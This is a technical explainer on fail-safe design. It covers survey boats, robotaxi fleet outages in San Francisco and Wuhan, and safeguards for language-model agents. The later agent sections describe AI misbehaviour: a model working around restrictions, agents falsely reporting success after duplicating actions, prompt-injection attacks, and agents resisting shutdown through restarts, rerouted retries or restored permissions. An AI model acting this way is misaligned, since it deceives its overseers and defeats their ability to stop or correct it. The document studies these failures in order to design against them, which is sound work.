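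Finishing the approved survey line gives an attacker less to gain from jamming the link. The designers can also check several holding areas and routes in advance and let the boat choose among them at random. Each option needs its own safety analysis, and the random choice makes the boat harder for nearby crews to predict. Announcing the boat's next move helps those crews but also tells the attacker where it is going.

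Jamming can block navigation signals as well as the oversight link, so a boat programmed to return home when it loses the link may fail to get there. The boat can estimate its position from its compass and speed, but an unknown current of 0.5 m/s would add as much as 1.8 km of error every hour. If the boat started 6 km from the lane, it could come within 2 km of it after just over two hours.

Spoofing, which feeds a receiver false signals, can be more dangerous because the boat may not notice it. A false position that moved sideways at 0.5 m/s would look like a current, and the boat would steer the wrong way to correct for it. The boat could check for this by comparing its sonar depths with the seabed it has already mapped, or its radar picture with the coastline. Sonar depths help little over flat seabed, and radar needs land within range.

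| Defence | What it helps against | Cost or remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Second link on another frequency | Radio faults and jamming of one frequency | Uses power, and a shared mast or broad jamming can disable both links |
| Directional antenna | Interference from other directions | Must stay aimed while the boat rolls |
| Navigation without satellites | Jamming and spoofing of position | Errors grow with time, or the boat needs landmarks |
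| Authenticated, numbered and expiring commands | Forged, replayed and delayed commands | Someone must protect and replace the keys |
| Several possible responses | Attacks that exploit a predictable response | More responses to test |

A second link as reliable as the first would cut the boat's time without oversight from about 11 hours to 37 minutes if the two failed independently. That assumption is doubtful because a storm or jamming could disable both links at once.

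Authentication can also make the boat declare a working link lost. If the operator on shore loses the key, the boat will reject every genuine heartbeat. A spare key, stored separately, would let the operator regain control. A switch on the hull would let a recovery crew take over without a key, but anyone else who climbed aboard could use it too.

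## Running a fleet when many vehicles need help at once

The survey boat's lost-link procedure assumes that only one boat has lost contact. Suppose a company runs 40 such boats through one satellite relay, and the relay fails. Each boat finishes its survey line, holds position and leaves for home when its fuel falls to the return reserve. If the boats carry similar amounts of fuel and work at similar distances from port, all 40 return at about the same time to a waiting area with room for six. They block the harbour entrance even though each boat followed an approved procedure.

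Vehicles in a fleet can get in each other's way, and they can also compete for something scarce, usually an operator's attention. On an ordinary day they need help at unrelated times, so a small staff can look after a large fleet. But a power cut or a failed server gives every vehicle the same problem at the same moment. This is a common-cause failure that affects a whole fleet rather than the backup parts inside one machine, so testing one vehicle at a time would not reveal it.

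Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, ran into both problems on city streets in 2025 and 2026.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many of its traffic lights. Waymo designs its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. A car may also ask a remote assistant to confirm its choice before it crosses. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests. These requests became backlogged, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

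Waymo says that it introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. This suggests that the individual cars had not become worse at crossing dark junctions. The checks caused a backlog when many cars needed them at once.

The 7,000 crossings are good evidence that the cars could usually handle a dark signal, but much weaker evidence about the delays, because Waymo did not publish how many requests the cars made or how long they waited for answers.

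Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the scale of the outage and the number of disabled traffic lights. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, is less forgiving. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* describes the road conditions as unusual but foreseeable, which seems fair because Waymo's cars had already been through smaller outages. He also points to images in which robotaxis appeared to stop in junctions and live traffic lanes, with some blocking others.

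Smith thinks such stops raise doubts about how to classify the cars. On the standard scale of driving automation, a level 3 system relies on a person to take over when it asks, while a level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Smith argues that level 3 may be more accurate if a car waiting for remote help pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not. He has campaigned for four years to add a minimum standard to the definition of a minimal risk condition.

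He also speculated about why help came late. The power cut might have disabled the wireless networks. The cars, which still control themselves while receiving remote assistance, might have rejected everything the assistants suggested. Or the company might have managed its queue of requests badly. Waymo's account, published three days after the outage, confirms that there was a backlog but doesn't explain how the company sorted the requests.

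### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

On 31 March 2026, about 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped in traffic in Wuhan. Police cited a system failure. Chinese media later reported that the cars had lost communication with the cloud and that a programmed response made them stop where they were. This was not an official finding, so the cause remains uncertain.

If the reporting is right, Baidu's problem in Wuhan called for different remedies from Waymo's in San Francisco. Waymo's assistants responded too slowly, so more of them would have helped. Baidu would still have been unable to reach its cars even with an assistant for each one.

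Stopping in place is designed with one car in mind. Other drivers can usually get round a single stationary car, but a hundred stationary cars can block several routes at once, including the ones that recovery crews need. A car that has lost only its connection can still sense its surroundings and steer, so it could continue to the next legal parking place and stop there.

### Ten assistants and a thousand cars

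A hypothetical fleet illustrates how quickly a queue can overwhelm remote staff. It has 1,000 cars and ten remote assistants, who each take an average of 30 seconds to answer a request and can together clear 1,200 an hour. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help once every two hours, which makes 500 requests an hour. If requests arrive at random and answer times vary around the average, a car has only about a 1% chance of having to wait, according to Erlang C, a standard formula from telephone engineering.

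Then the lights go out, and each car requests help every five minutes. The fleet now sends 12,000 requests an hour, ten times as many as the assistants can handle. If that rate continued, the backlog would grow by 10,800 requests an hour.

It can't grow that large, because there are only 1,000 cars, and a car waiting for an answer doesn't drive to another junction and ask again. As more cars stop, fewer are left to send requests. The queue settles when the cars still driving send 20 requests a minute, which is exactly what the assistants can answer:

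cars driving = 20 requests a minute × 5 minutes = 100

The assistants are helping another 10 cars, and the remaining 890 are waiting. Each car drives for five minutes, then waits about 44.5 minutes for its next answer. The fleet reaches this state quickly. If every car is moving when the power fails, about 570 have stopped after five minutes and about 780 after ten.

The limit on the backlog is not reassuring, because the cars that have stopped sending requests are stationary in the road. It can also mislead control-room managers who watch only the rate of new requests. That rate would settle at 1,200 an hour, just within the assistants' capacity, while nine-tenths of the fleet stood still.

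The ten assistants also fall behind long before requests reach ten times capacity. They can't keep up once each car requests help more often than about every 50 minutes, which is only about two and a half times this fleet's ordinary rate.

The table shows what happens if the company triples its staff, and if the cars handle four out of five dark junctions without requesting help, which increases the gap between requests to 25 minutes.

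| Assistants | Driving time between requests | Cars driving | Cars waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 minutes | 100 | 890 | 44.5 minutes |
| 30 | 5 minutes | 300 | 670 | 11 minutes |
| 10 | 25 minutes | 500 | 490 | 24.5 minutes |
| 30 | 25 minutes | 980 | Almost none | Almost none |

Neither change is enough alone, but together they bring the load down to about two-thirds of capacity.

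All these figures assume that each answer takes 30 seconds. An assistant looking at an unfamiliar junction full of stranded traffic could easily need 45 seconds, and ten assistants would then clear only 800 requests an hour. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026) covers how to train, qualify and assess remote assistants, and the human factors that affect their performance. A company could use realistic drills in that training to measure answer times under pressure, then plan its staffing around them.

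### Letting cars decide more for themselves

Reducing the number of requests also avoids hiring people who would sit idle on most days. Waymo took this approach after the outage and began sending its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. A single dark signal in a district with power might be a camera fault or an unusual kind of junction. If the car has independent information that the whole district has lost power, a dark signal is expected, and the car has less reason to request help.

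The confirmation checks presumably caught some mistakes, though, and a false outage notice would turn off those checks in every car at once. Designers could limit the damage by making each notice cover a named area and expire after an hour unless somebody renews it. The cars should also keep requesting confirmation in cases the notice doesn't settle, such as junctions where police are directing traffic. Police had to do this at some junctions in San Francisco, and a car that treated one as a four-way stop might drive off against an officer's signal.

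One assistant can also handle the same request for many cars. If 60 cars request help at the same junction within an hour, an assistant who has checked it once could approve the crossing for every car that arrives in the next ten minutes. Each car would still check for people and traffic in its path. The approval should lapse early if any car reports a change, such as an officer arriving.

### Answering the right car first

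The order in which staff answer requests matters, as well as how many they answer. Smith has observed that companies across the industry lack adequate systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, and warns that this can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would.

Suppose six of the 1,000 cars are stuck in a line, and the front car's request is 800th in the queue. At 20 answers a minute, it waits 40 minutes. Meanwhile, the assistants answer the five cars behind it, which can't move. By the time the front car clears the way, the traffic has changed and those five may have to ask again. If the assistants had answered the front car first, they could have got the whole line moving.

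To do this, the assistants need software that maps the whole fleet and identifies which cars are blocking others. Smith suspects this is difficult for companies whose driving and assistance systems treat each car as independent. The software should also give priority to a car blocking an ambulance, even if no other robotaxi is behind it.

### Cutting the fleet before the queue grows

A company can also shed load by parking some of its cars, just as a single vehicle gives up its less important functions. If each car needs help every five minutes, ten assistants can support at most about 110 cars. If the company parked the other 890 as soon as the power failed, nearly as many cars would be driving as in the overloaded fleet, and the rest would be at the kerb instead of stopped in the road.

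This works only if the company acts early, because most of the fleet stops within the first ten minutes. It might set an automatic rule to refuse new passengers once the average wait for help passes one minute, and to send empty cars to park once it passes two. Cars with passengers would finish their trips first. The company would also need to work out before the outage where 890 cars could legally park.

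Waymo paused its service as the outage persisted and officials urged people to stay off the roads. It is hard to judge whether an earlier pause would have prevented the delays, since Waymo hasn't published when the backlog began.

Parked cars then have to get home without causing another jam, which is presumably why Waymo brought its cars back in waves. Reconnections should be staggered too, because if 1,000 cars reconnect to a server in the second after a link returns, they may overload the server and lose the link again. If each car waits a random time of up to ten minutes, the server receives fewer than two connections a second on average. A car that is blocking traffic should reconnect immediately.

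A random delay would not solve the survey boats' problem, because it adds no room to their harbour. Their designers could instead give each boat its own place in one of seven waiting areas that hold six boats each. They would have to assign the places before departure, because nobody can direct the boats once the relay fails.

### Spare staff and separate networks

If a company kept all 1,000 cars on the road and each requested help every five minutes, the requests would fully occupy 91 assistants, and the company would need more to keep waits short. On an ordinary day, it needs ten. Few companies would pay 80 extra assistants just to be ready for a power cut, but they could train other employees to answer simple requests or borrow assistants from cities with few requests. Borrowing would be less reliable in a national software failure, when every city needs help, and borrowed assistants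 would need to know the local streets and rules.

Extra staff can't help cars that can't reach them. Smith asks whether Waymo's cars can use several mobile networks, or something other than a mobile network, because a power cut could disable communications along with the traffic lights. Two mobile networks may still depend on the same electricity supply. If the press explanation of the Wuhan stoppage is correct, the link to the cloud failed, and a second network leading to the same failed servers would not have helped. A company therefore has to check the whole path from the car to the assistant's screen for anything that the main and backup connections share.

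### Recovering cars that cannot move

Some vehicles need a person at the scene. San Francisco had another traffic jam after the fireworks on 4 July 2026. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo cars caught in it apparently ran out of battery and stopped in the road. Waymo employees and local authorities, particularly the fire department, took several hours to reach and move them. The article relies on news reports and social media posts, so the number of cars and why each one stopped are uncertain.

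The explanation is plausible because a waiting car still uses power. Suppose a robotaxi has 9 kilowatt-hours left, and its computers, sensors and air conditioning draw 3 kilowatts. If it needs 4 kilowatt-hours to reach the depot, it must set off within an hour and 40 minutes. The survey boat's return reserve works in the same way, but a car in a jam can't leave when it needs to, as a boat in open water can. The company therefore has to keep cars with a low charge away from big events, or have them park while they can still get out of the traffic.

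A remote assistant cannot move a car with a flat battery. Suppose 100 cars are stranded, roughly as many as in Wuhan, and each of ten crews needs 20 minutes per car, including travel. Clearing them all would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, or longer if the crews got stuck in the same traffic.

Fire crews and police often reach the cars first. Smith argues that first responders in cities such as San Francisco are in effect subsidising the companies that run these services. He and Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that allow for lost communications, overwhelmed assistants and overwhelmed retrieval crews all at once. Smith wants local officials involved in that planning because they are often well informed but have little power over the companies. Waymo has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars and promised after the outage to update that training. The training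 is useful, but it still leaves responders doing part of the work.

### California's rules

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules on 28 April 2026 that address several of these problems. Some took effect immediately and others will follow in stages, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

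| Subject | What the California rules provide |
|---|---|
| Calls from first responders | The company must respond within 30 seconds |
| Emergency zones | The company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of an official electronic order |
| Remote staff | Remote drivers and assistants must meet licensing, permit and training standards |
| Stopped vehicles | The company must report immobilisations and system failures |
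| Manual control | First responders must have access to a way of overriding the car |
| Restrictions | The DMV may limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or operation in bad weather |

The 30-second rule creates a second queue. If the ten assistants in the example also answered the phone, a firefighter beside a stranded car could wait behind hundreds of requests from cars about traffic lights. The company therefore needs separate staff for these calls, or a rule that assistants always answer them first.

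The order to leave an emergency zone depends on the oversight link. A company can comply with its duty by sending the instruction within two minutes, but a car that has lost contact won't receive it, and a car stuck in traffic may receive it but be unable to leave. Companies should also check where the cars will go, because sending 50 cars out by the same street could block the fire engines the order was meant to help.

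The reports of immobilised vehicles may be the most useful part of the rules. If they include times and places, the DMV could use them to check whether many cars stopped together. It could then limit the fleet size of a company that can look after 100 cars but not 1,000.

### Shanghai's rules

Shanghai relies more on staffing. Its new measures for testing and demonstrating automated vehicles took effect on 30 October 2026. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide prepared with the help of language models, summarises the final text. Each car must have its own remote safety officer by default, but with approval one officer may look after up to three cars. If a driverless test or demonstration vehicle can't move, it must carry out a minimal-risk response, and the company must dispatch staff to it within 15 minutes.

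The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市智能网联汽车测试与示范实施办法（修订稿）*, the official consultation draft, gave companies two hours from the fault to send someone. The city later cut this to 15 minutes, but a limit on dispatch doesn't guarantee when the road will be clear. With 100 stranded cars and ten crews, the last car could still be there three hours later.

At one officer for every three cars, a fleet of 1,000 would need 334 officers, several times as many as would be busy in the illustrative power cut. That ratio should prevent a queue like San Francisco's, but a large commercial service might struggle to afford it, and it would not help if the fleet lost its communications link.

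To prepare for a lost link, the draft required companies running cars without a safety officer on board to have backup control links, and their cars to store data they couldn't transmit. As part of its minimal-risk strategy, a car had to be able to change lanes, which would let it leave a live lane without help. Its remote-support functions had to accept emergency instructions from the police as well as guidance from the company. These requirements are sensible, but the final text may differ.

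### China's national standard

China's first mandatory safety standard for level 3 and level 4 driving systems, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027 and replaces a recommended standard from 2024. It applies to passenger and freight vehicles, and the Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* reports that it will cover robotaxis. TechNode lists remote assistance among the subjects in the final text. These summaries don't describe what a car must do if its communications or remote assistance fail, so a company preparing for 2027 will need to read the standard itself.

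The standard's general test requires a system to perform at least as safely as a qualified and attentive driver, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. A car that stopped in a live lane whenever it lost its remote connection would probably fail, since an attentive driver would pull over. A car that paused to ask for advice at a junction where the traffic lights were out might pass, because a careful driver would also hesitate there. But a whole fleet may rely on the same small group of remote staff for that advice, while human drivers decide for themselves. Assessing one car at a time could therefore lead to approval of a fleet that would stop during a power cut, when many cars would ask for help at once.

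## Applying the methods to software agents

A software agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a database, an email account or a web browser, for hours without help. Suppose the survey boat's owners run one on shore. It turns the boat's depth readings into charts, publishes them, emails clients and pays suppliers, taking about 30 actions a minute. This figure is illustrative, like those for the boat.

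The agent can usually pause without danger, so stopping is a better default for it than for the boat, which may drift towards a shipping lane. A badly timed pause can still do harm, for example if the agent has withdrawn an old chart and not yet published the new one.

The methods work less well when the fault lies in the agent's goals or judgement. As with the boat's learned controller, there is no broken part to find. The danger comes from the agent continuing to act, so a spare computer would only keep the bad plan running.

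*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) examined the logs of 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on question-answering tasks. The first error typically came less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 68 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven of them. Restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough to recover in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so a restored agent would have repeated the error. An AI model made these judgements without a systematic human check, and nobody reran the agents to test them.

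### Permissions that expire

Like the boat, a software agent should never gain authority when it loses oversight. Permissions that expire unless someone renews them work like the boat's heartbeat timer. If the overseer grants access for 10 minutes at a time and then stops renewing it, the access ends without a stop command. At 30 actions a minute, the agent can take at most 300 unsupervised actions after the last renewal.

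The services that receive the agent's requests should enforce the time limit, for example by refusing an access code more than 10 minutes old. If the agent's own software kept the time, a fault there could extend the permission. Any helper programs the agent starts should use the same access code, so that they lose access when the agent does.

A one-minute permission would cut the 300 actions to 30, but someone would have to renew it 480 times in an eight-hour day and would probably start approving without looking. An automatic monitor can keep checking every time, though it may miss errors that a person would notice. If it renews a 10-minute permission every five minutes, it also has at least five minutes to recover from an outage before the agent has to pause.

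Three hundred actions can do a lot of damage, so a separate cap permits only five irreversible ones in each 10-minute period. The agent could still take all five in 10 seconds. If the cap resets every period, the agent could take 240 irreversible actions in an eight-hour day, so the designers might add a daily limit. Ten copies of the agent need to share one counter, or together they could take 50 irreversible actions in each period. The counter should also measure the effects of each command, because a single command can email 1,000 clients.

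### Recognising irreversible actions

The cap works only if software can tell which actions are irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes, from R0 for actions that only read information to R4 for the hardest to undo. Sending information to outsiders is R4 even if the agent can delete the message afterwards, because someone may already have read it. The system also assigns R4 to any action it doesn't recognise. By default, it asks for approval for actions rated R2 or higher.

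R1 covers changes that the agent can reverse exactly. A change qualifies only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent can restore that state without a person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

Waghmare and Sufi applied this scheme to recordings of 2,158 agent runs, some of which contained planted malicious instructions. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action, and their system would have asked for approval before that action in every case. A simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes would have caught 18 of the 29. Catching the other 11 depended on treating web access as a possible way to leak data.

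In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the system would have asked for approval for 1,904 of 8,761 actions, or about 22%. At that rate, the chart agent would need 65 approvals in 10 minutes, one every nine seconds. Nobody could review them properly, so the designers would have to slow the agent down or give it work with fewer risky actions. The classes are also disputable. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft labels with help from an AI model, only 75 stayed the same and 67 moved to a higher class.

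### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's state that it can return to after a fault. If a crash corrupts a half-finished chart, the agent can continue from the last good version. But if it chose the wrong tide table at the start, the restored agent will probably use the same table again. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the agent's context and working environment together and keeps a memory of earlier attempts, which gives the agent a better chance of trying something different.

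Restoring an old copy can also destroy good work. Suppose the agent edits a shared chart at 10:00 and a surveyor corrects another part of it at 10:20. If the agent then restores its 9:55 copy, the surveyor's correction disappears. Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this problem with small text files. A merge that also accounted for later changes preserved edits to separate paragraphs and left overlapping ones for someone to resolve.

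### Compensating actions

Restoring a checkpoint can't unsend an email, so the agent may need a compensating action, which offsets an effect it can't erase. In the saga pattern, borrowed from database engineering, designers split a long task into steps and pair each with a compensating action. If a later step fails, the software runs the compensating actions in reverse order. Suppose the chart agent books a recovery vessel, pays a deposit and tells the client the date, but the harbour then refuses entry. The agent would send the client a correction, request a refund and cancel the booking.

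*POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that adapt this idea to AI agents. SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions when it plans the task, while STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions for a separate agent to undo.

Compensation can leave some of the harm in place, since the client may already have hired a crew for the wrong date. It can also fail. If each of the three compensating actions works 95% of the time, independently of the others, all three work only 86% of the time. Designers should therefore put the steps that are hardest to compensate for as late in the task as possible.

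*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires explicit authorisation for actions that no later action can compensate for. It also identifies rollback as the part of its design that current software is furthest from supporting. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability and that undoing external effects was even rarer.

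### Retrying without acting twice

If the chart agent pays a supplier and the connection times out, the payment may have gone through with only the reply lost. Retrying could pay the bill twice, and giving up could leave it unpaid. Checking the account first usually helps, but if the original request is still in transit, the account shows no payment, the agent pays again, and the original payment arrives afterwards. Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that an agent that always completes its task can't rule out a double payment by checking alone, unless it knows the longest time a request can be delayed.

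An idempotency key prevents duplicate actions. It is a unique label on the request, and the service acts only once on each label, however many copies arrive.

Li tested nine recent models on six simulated services, including billing and email. When only the reply was lost, the leading models checked before retrying and duplicated the action in 0.5% of trials, but they duplicated it in 56% when the original request was still in transit. Offering a key for every action that changed something cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. In *UndoBench* (2026), which mainly tested two small models on 12 groups of tasks, Wang and colleagues report that naive retries duplicated effects in 53% of trials after a lost reply.

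The duplicates that remained in Li's tests came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the retry. Language models are prone to these errors because they write each request from scratch, so ordinary software should attach the key and reuse it instead. The overseer also cannot rely on the agent to report a duplicate, since Li found that agents reported success in 90% of the trials in which they had caused one.

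### Stopping when monitoring fails

If an automatic monitor renews the chart agent's permission, the agent will stop if the monitor crashes, but not if the monitor keeps running and misses a problem. The designers therefore have to decide what the monitor must check before it renews the permission.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work by itself for long periods. During limited internal use, it sometimes worked around restrictions where earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. Checking actions one at a time was not enough, because each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something the user would not have approved. OpenAI paused access to the model.

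The company then built new tests from the failures it had seen and trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions and that those they missed were low in severity. It then restored limited internal access to the model. OpenAI gives no detection or false-alarm rates, and the replays did not always reproduce the original behaviour. It also says it had seen no serious circumvention since restoring access, but that covers only the several weeks before 20 July 2026.

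### A telescope with four levels of fallback

A service can sometimes continue after its AI model stops, if simpler software can take over. *JW-ASTClaw* (Tong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that has controlled a solar telescope in Ganyu, China, since April 2026. A language model chooses the observations, with advice from three agents that assess image quality, clouds and solar activity.

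| Level | What controls the telescope | What Tong and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A remote language model | Commands take under 5 seconds from request to execution |
| 1 | A language model at the station, using simpler data summaries | Summaries take under 100 milliseconds, but the local model awaits hardware and has no benchmark results |
| 2 | The original rule-based software | Responds within 500 milliseconds and has run for 2.5 years |
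| 3 | People | No timing |

The system drops to level 1 after three failed attempts to reach the remote model, and Tong and colleagues found that this switch took under 60 seconds. They tested the image-analysis modules mostly on archived data. The cloud detector, for example, found every cloud obstruction on ten dates without a false alarm. All the evidence comes from one site and includes no extreme weather.

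The local model matters more than its place in the table suggests, because Tong and colleagues plan to isolate the telescope from outside networks once it is in full service. The local model would then do the work that the remote one does now. Their claim that the system never performs worse than the old rules also rests on its design. Separate software and hardware checks reject commands outside safe limits, but a command within those limits can still waste an hour of observation.

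A single successful call returns the system to level 0, so an unreliable network could make it switch back and forth, as the survey boat's overheating engine could. More importantly, the switch responds only when the model fails to respond, so a model that promptly returns poor decisions stays in control.

### Freezing the last agreed settings

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) proposes a different response for the data centres, optical networks and power systems that AI depends on. Separate agents control each of these, and a central layer checks that their plans work together. If an agent loses contact with that layer, it falls back to its last valid local policy and freezes its settings at the last combination that worked for all the systems. This stops it from making a change that helps its own system but overloads another.

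Cruzes also covers the loss of the simulation that normally checks each action in advance. Without it, the agents may take only actions approved beforehand as low-risk, so they cannot use more power, move computing jobs or change network routes.

The paper is a tutorial-survey, and the section that specifies the freeze reports no test of it. Cruzes accepts that frozen agents respond less well to change. For example, settings that suited a cool morning might overheat a data centre by the afternoon, so local temperature protection must still be able to override the freeze. The link could also fail while a new plan is spreading, leaving some agents frozen on the new settings and others on the old. Numbering each plan would help detect this mismatch, and the agents could keep the old plan until all had confirmed the new one.

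### Should the agent stop by default?

Designers who put availability first argue that interruptions also do harm. A solar flare that the telescope misses will not happen again, and a data centre that shuts down cuts off all its users. Frequent false alarms may also lead people to approve everything or switch the monitor off. OpenAI says its first safeguards were deliberately conservative and that it has been tuning them to interrupt less.

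The case for stopping is that an unsupervised agent can do harm quickly, and the judgement it would use to decide whether to continue may itself be faulty. If monitoring of the chart agent failed for two hours and the agent kept working, it would take 3,600 unsupervised actions. A permission that expired after 10 minutes would limit that to 300, but nearly two hours' work would go undone.

That drawback seems acceptable for the chart agent, because a late chart rarely hurts anyone. When people depend on a service from minute to minute, the service has to continue, but the agent can still stop if trusted software, such as the telescope's original rules, is ready to replace it. Without such a replacement, designers could let the agent keep reading and reporting but block it from changing anything. If even that would be dangerous, they probably shouldn't give an agent sole control of the service.

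### Resilience without resistance to correction

Retries, restarts and backups help an agent survive interruptions, including stop orders. If the agent's software treats every obstacle as a fault, it will use the same remedies against its operators. A watchdog timer could restart an agent that someone has just shut down, or a retry rule could send a refused request by another route. OpenAI similarly notes that its model's persistence made it useful but also gave it more chances to take unwanted actions.

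The agent has to handle refusals differently from faults. A timeout is a fault, and the agent may retry with the same idempotency key. "Access denied" usually reflects somebody's decision, so the agent should leave that action alone, report the refusal and wait. When the agent can't tell which it has met, treating the obstacle as a refusal normally causes only some delay.

Restoring an agent from a checkpoint can accidentally undo a correction. Suppose an operator withdraws the chart agent's permission to make payments at 10:00, and after a crash at 10:05 the agent reloads its state from 9:55. If the permission is part of that state, the agent gets it back. Wang and colleagues mention research that calls this "authority resurrection". Permissions, stop orders and action counters should therefore be stored where the agent cannot restore or edit them. Backup copies of an agent should also not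 be able to outvote a stop order or replace a copy that an operator has stopped.

Training can make an agent resist being stopped, even if nobody designed it to. If an agent earns reward only for finishing tasks, it loses reward whenever it is stopped, and training may favour behaviour that makes a stop less likely. Designers can reward stopping promptly as highly as finishing a task, but the safety case would still need evidence that this had worked.

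An agent that accepts correction should still check that an order comes from someone entitled to give it. It may also need a moment to leave its work in a safe state before it stops, just as the boat first leaves the shipping lane. The chart agent might have 60 seconds to restore the old chart, using only clean-up actions that its designers listed in advance. Its access should then end whether or not it has finished, because a faulty agent could otherwise keep finding more to clean up.

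## Testing rare failures and absent operators

Most of the safeguards described so far do nothing during normal operation. The survey boat could finish dozens of voyages without needing its backup controller or its anchor, so a clean record is little evidence that they work. Testers have to create the rare conditions on purpose, without an operator stepping in to rescue the boat.

A test plan usually moves from cheap tests to expensive ones. The stages overlap, since testers can inject faults in a simulator, on a workbench or at sea.

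| Stage | Example on the survey boat | What it can show | What a pass does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component tests | Shake, soak and heat the compass connector | The part survives the listed conditions | The parts work together |
| Simulation | Run thousands of virtual voyages with ships and storms | The software decides well in situations too dangerous to stage | The real sea and sensors match the model |
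| Hardware in the loop | Connect the boat's real computer to simulated sensors and a simulated engine | The computer meets its deadlines and restarts properly | The real sensors, cables and engine cope |
| Fault injection | Freeze the compass reading | The boat detects this fault and recovers | The boat handles faults nobody injected |
| Link-outage drills | Switch off the shore transmitter | The whole lost-link procedure works, including the return of control | The boat copes with other kinds of outage or worse weather |
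| Field trials | Complete real surveys with an escort vessel | The boat does its job in the conditions it met | Rare failures are rare enough |
| Staged release | Run one boat, then five, then 40 | Larger numbers and new places cause no common problems | The next, harsher stage will be safe |

### The gap between simulation and reality

Farrell and colleagues use the term "reality gap" for the noise, hardware limits and unforeseen interactions that a model leaves out. One of their cases is a drone that inspects underground mines without GPS. If it loses its signal, it must retrace its path and land by itself. Its engineers used laboratory experiments and a simulator that models the mine, the drone's controls and obstacles such as people. The workshop report still lists stronger evidence for harsh underground conditions as an open problem.

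Testers can measure part of the gap between simulation and reality by writing down the simulator's prediction before each physical trial. Suppose the simulator predicts that the survey boat will stop in 40 metres, but at sea the boat needs 46 metres on average and 52 at worst. Because the worst stop is 12 metres longer than predicted, the backup controller's switching distance must rise from 58 metres to at least 70. The testers should also recheck every simulated run in which the boat missed something by less than 12 metres.

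Farrell and colleagues describe a more systematic version for a robot that hands a table leg to a person. Before the robot lets go, the person's gaze, hand position and grip must be right. The engineers used formal verification, simulation and physical experiments, and used results from each method to correct the models or requirements behind the others. This seems better than never revisiting a simulation once the system has passed it, because a surprise at sea is evidence that earlier simulated results were wrong.

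### Injecting faults

A fault-injection test specifies the fault, its location, start time and duration, and what the system should do. The start time can matter a lot. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a benchmark that corrupts a simulated car's mission commands, for example by making it skip a checkpoint or cross a restricted area. The benchmark activates these faults near the relevant checkpoint or boundary, where the car has the least room to recover. A tester of the survey boat would likewise cut the engine just as the boat entered the shipping lane, as well as in open water.

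*SLAM-Based Navigation and Fault Resilience in a Surveillance Quadcopter* (2025) reports a simulated test in which the experimenters cut the thrust of one of a drone's four rotors to zero during forward flight. The software took 1.3 seconds on average to detect the failure, and the drone landed an average of 0.65 metres from the centre of its emergency zone. It recovered in eight of ten runs, which shows that recovery is possible, but the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 44% to 97%.

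Testers can also search for failures automatically with fuzzing, which generates large numbers of unusual inputs or sequences of events. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) describes SaFUZZ, a fuzzer that looked for failures when a drone system called Drone Response changed modes. SaFUZZ reported 11 failures. One of the researchers reviewed the logs with the drone system's lead architect, and they judged seven to be genuine mode failures, one to be a fault in the underlying autopilot and three to be false alarms.

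A precision of eight out of 11 is good, but precision doesn't measure how many faults the fuzzer missed. Testers can estimate that by planting known faults. If they plant 20 in the survey boat's software and the fuzzer finds 15, it probably misses about a quarter of similar faults, and it may miss a much larger share of the kinds nobody thought to plant.

#### Combined faults

Faults that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. In *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025), language models wrote the test cases and the experimenters injected the faults into a simulated vehicle as it ran. One test delayed the signal from the engine-speed sensor while the accelerator-pedal sensor was stuck at one value. The vehicle behaved abnormally from 170 to 300 seconds, but its speed steadied for a while between 190 and 230 seconds. A tester who stopped the run at 220 seconds could have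 mistaken the steady speed for a successful recovery.

The number of fault combinations grows quickly. With 30 possible faults there are 435 pairs, and testing each pair in all five of the boat's modes would require 2,175 tests. At ten minutes each, these would take about 15 days on one simulator. Sets of three faults would take about 140 days. It makes sense to start with faults that share a cause, such as a storm that blocks the link and clutters the radar.

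#### Slow degradation

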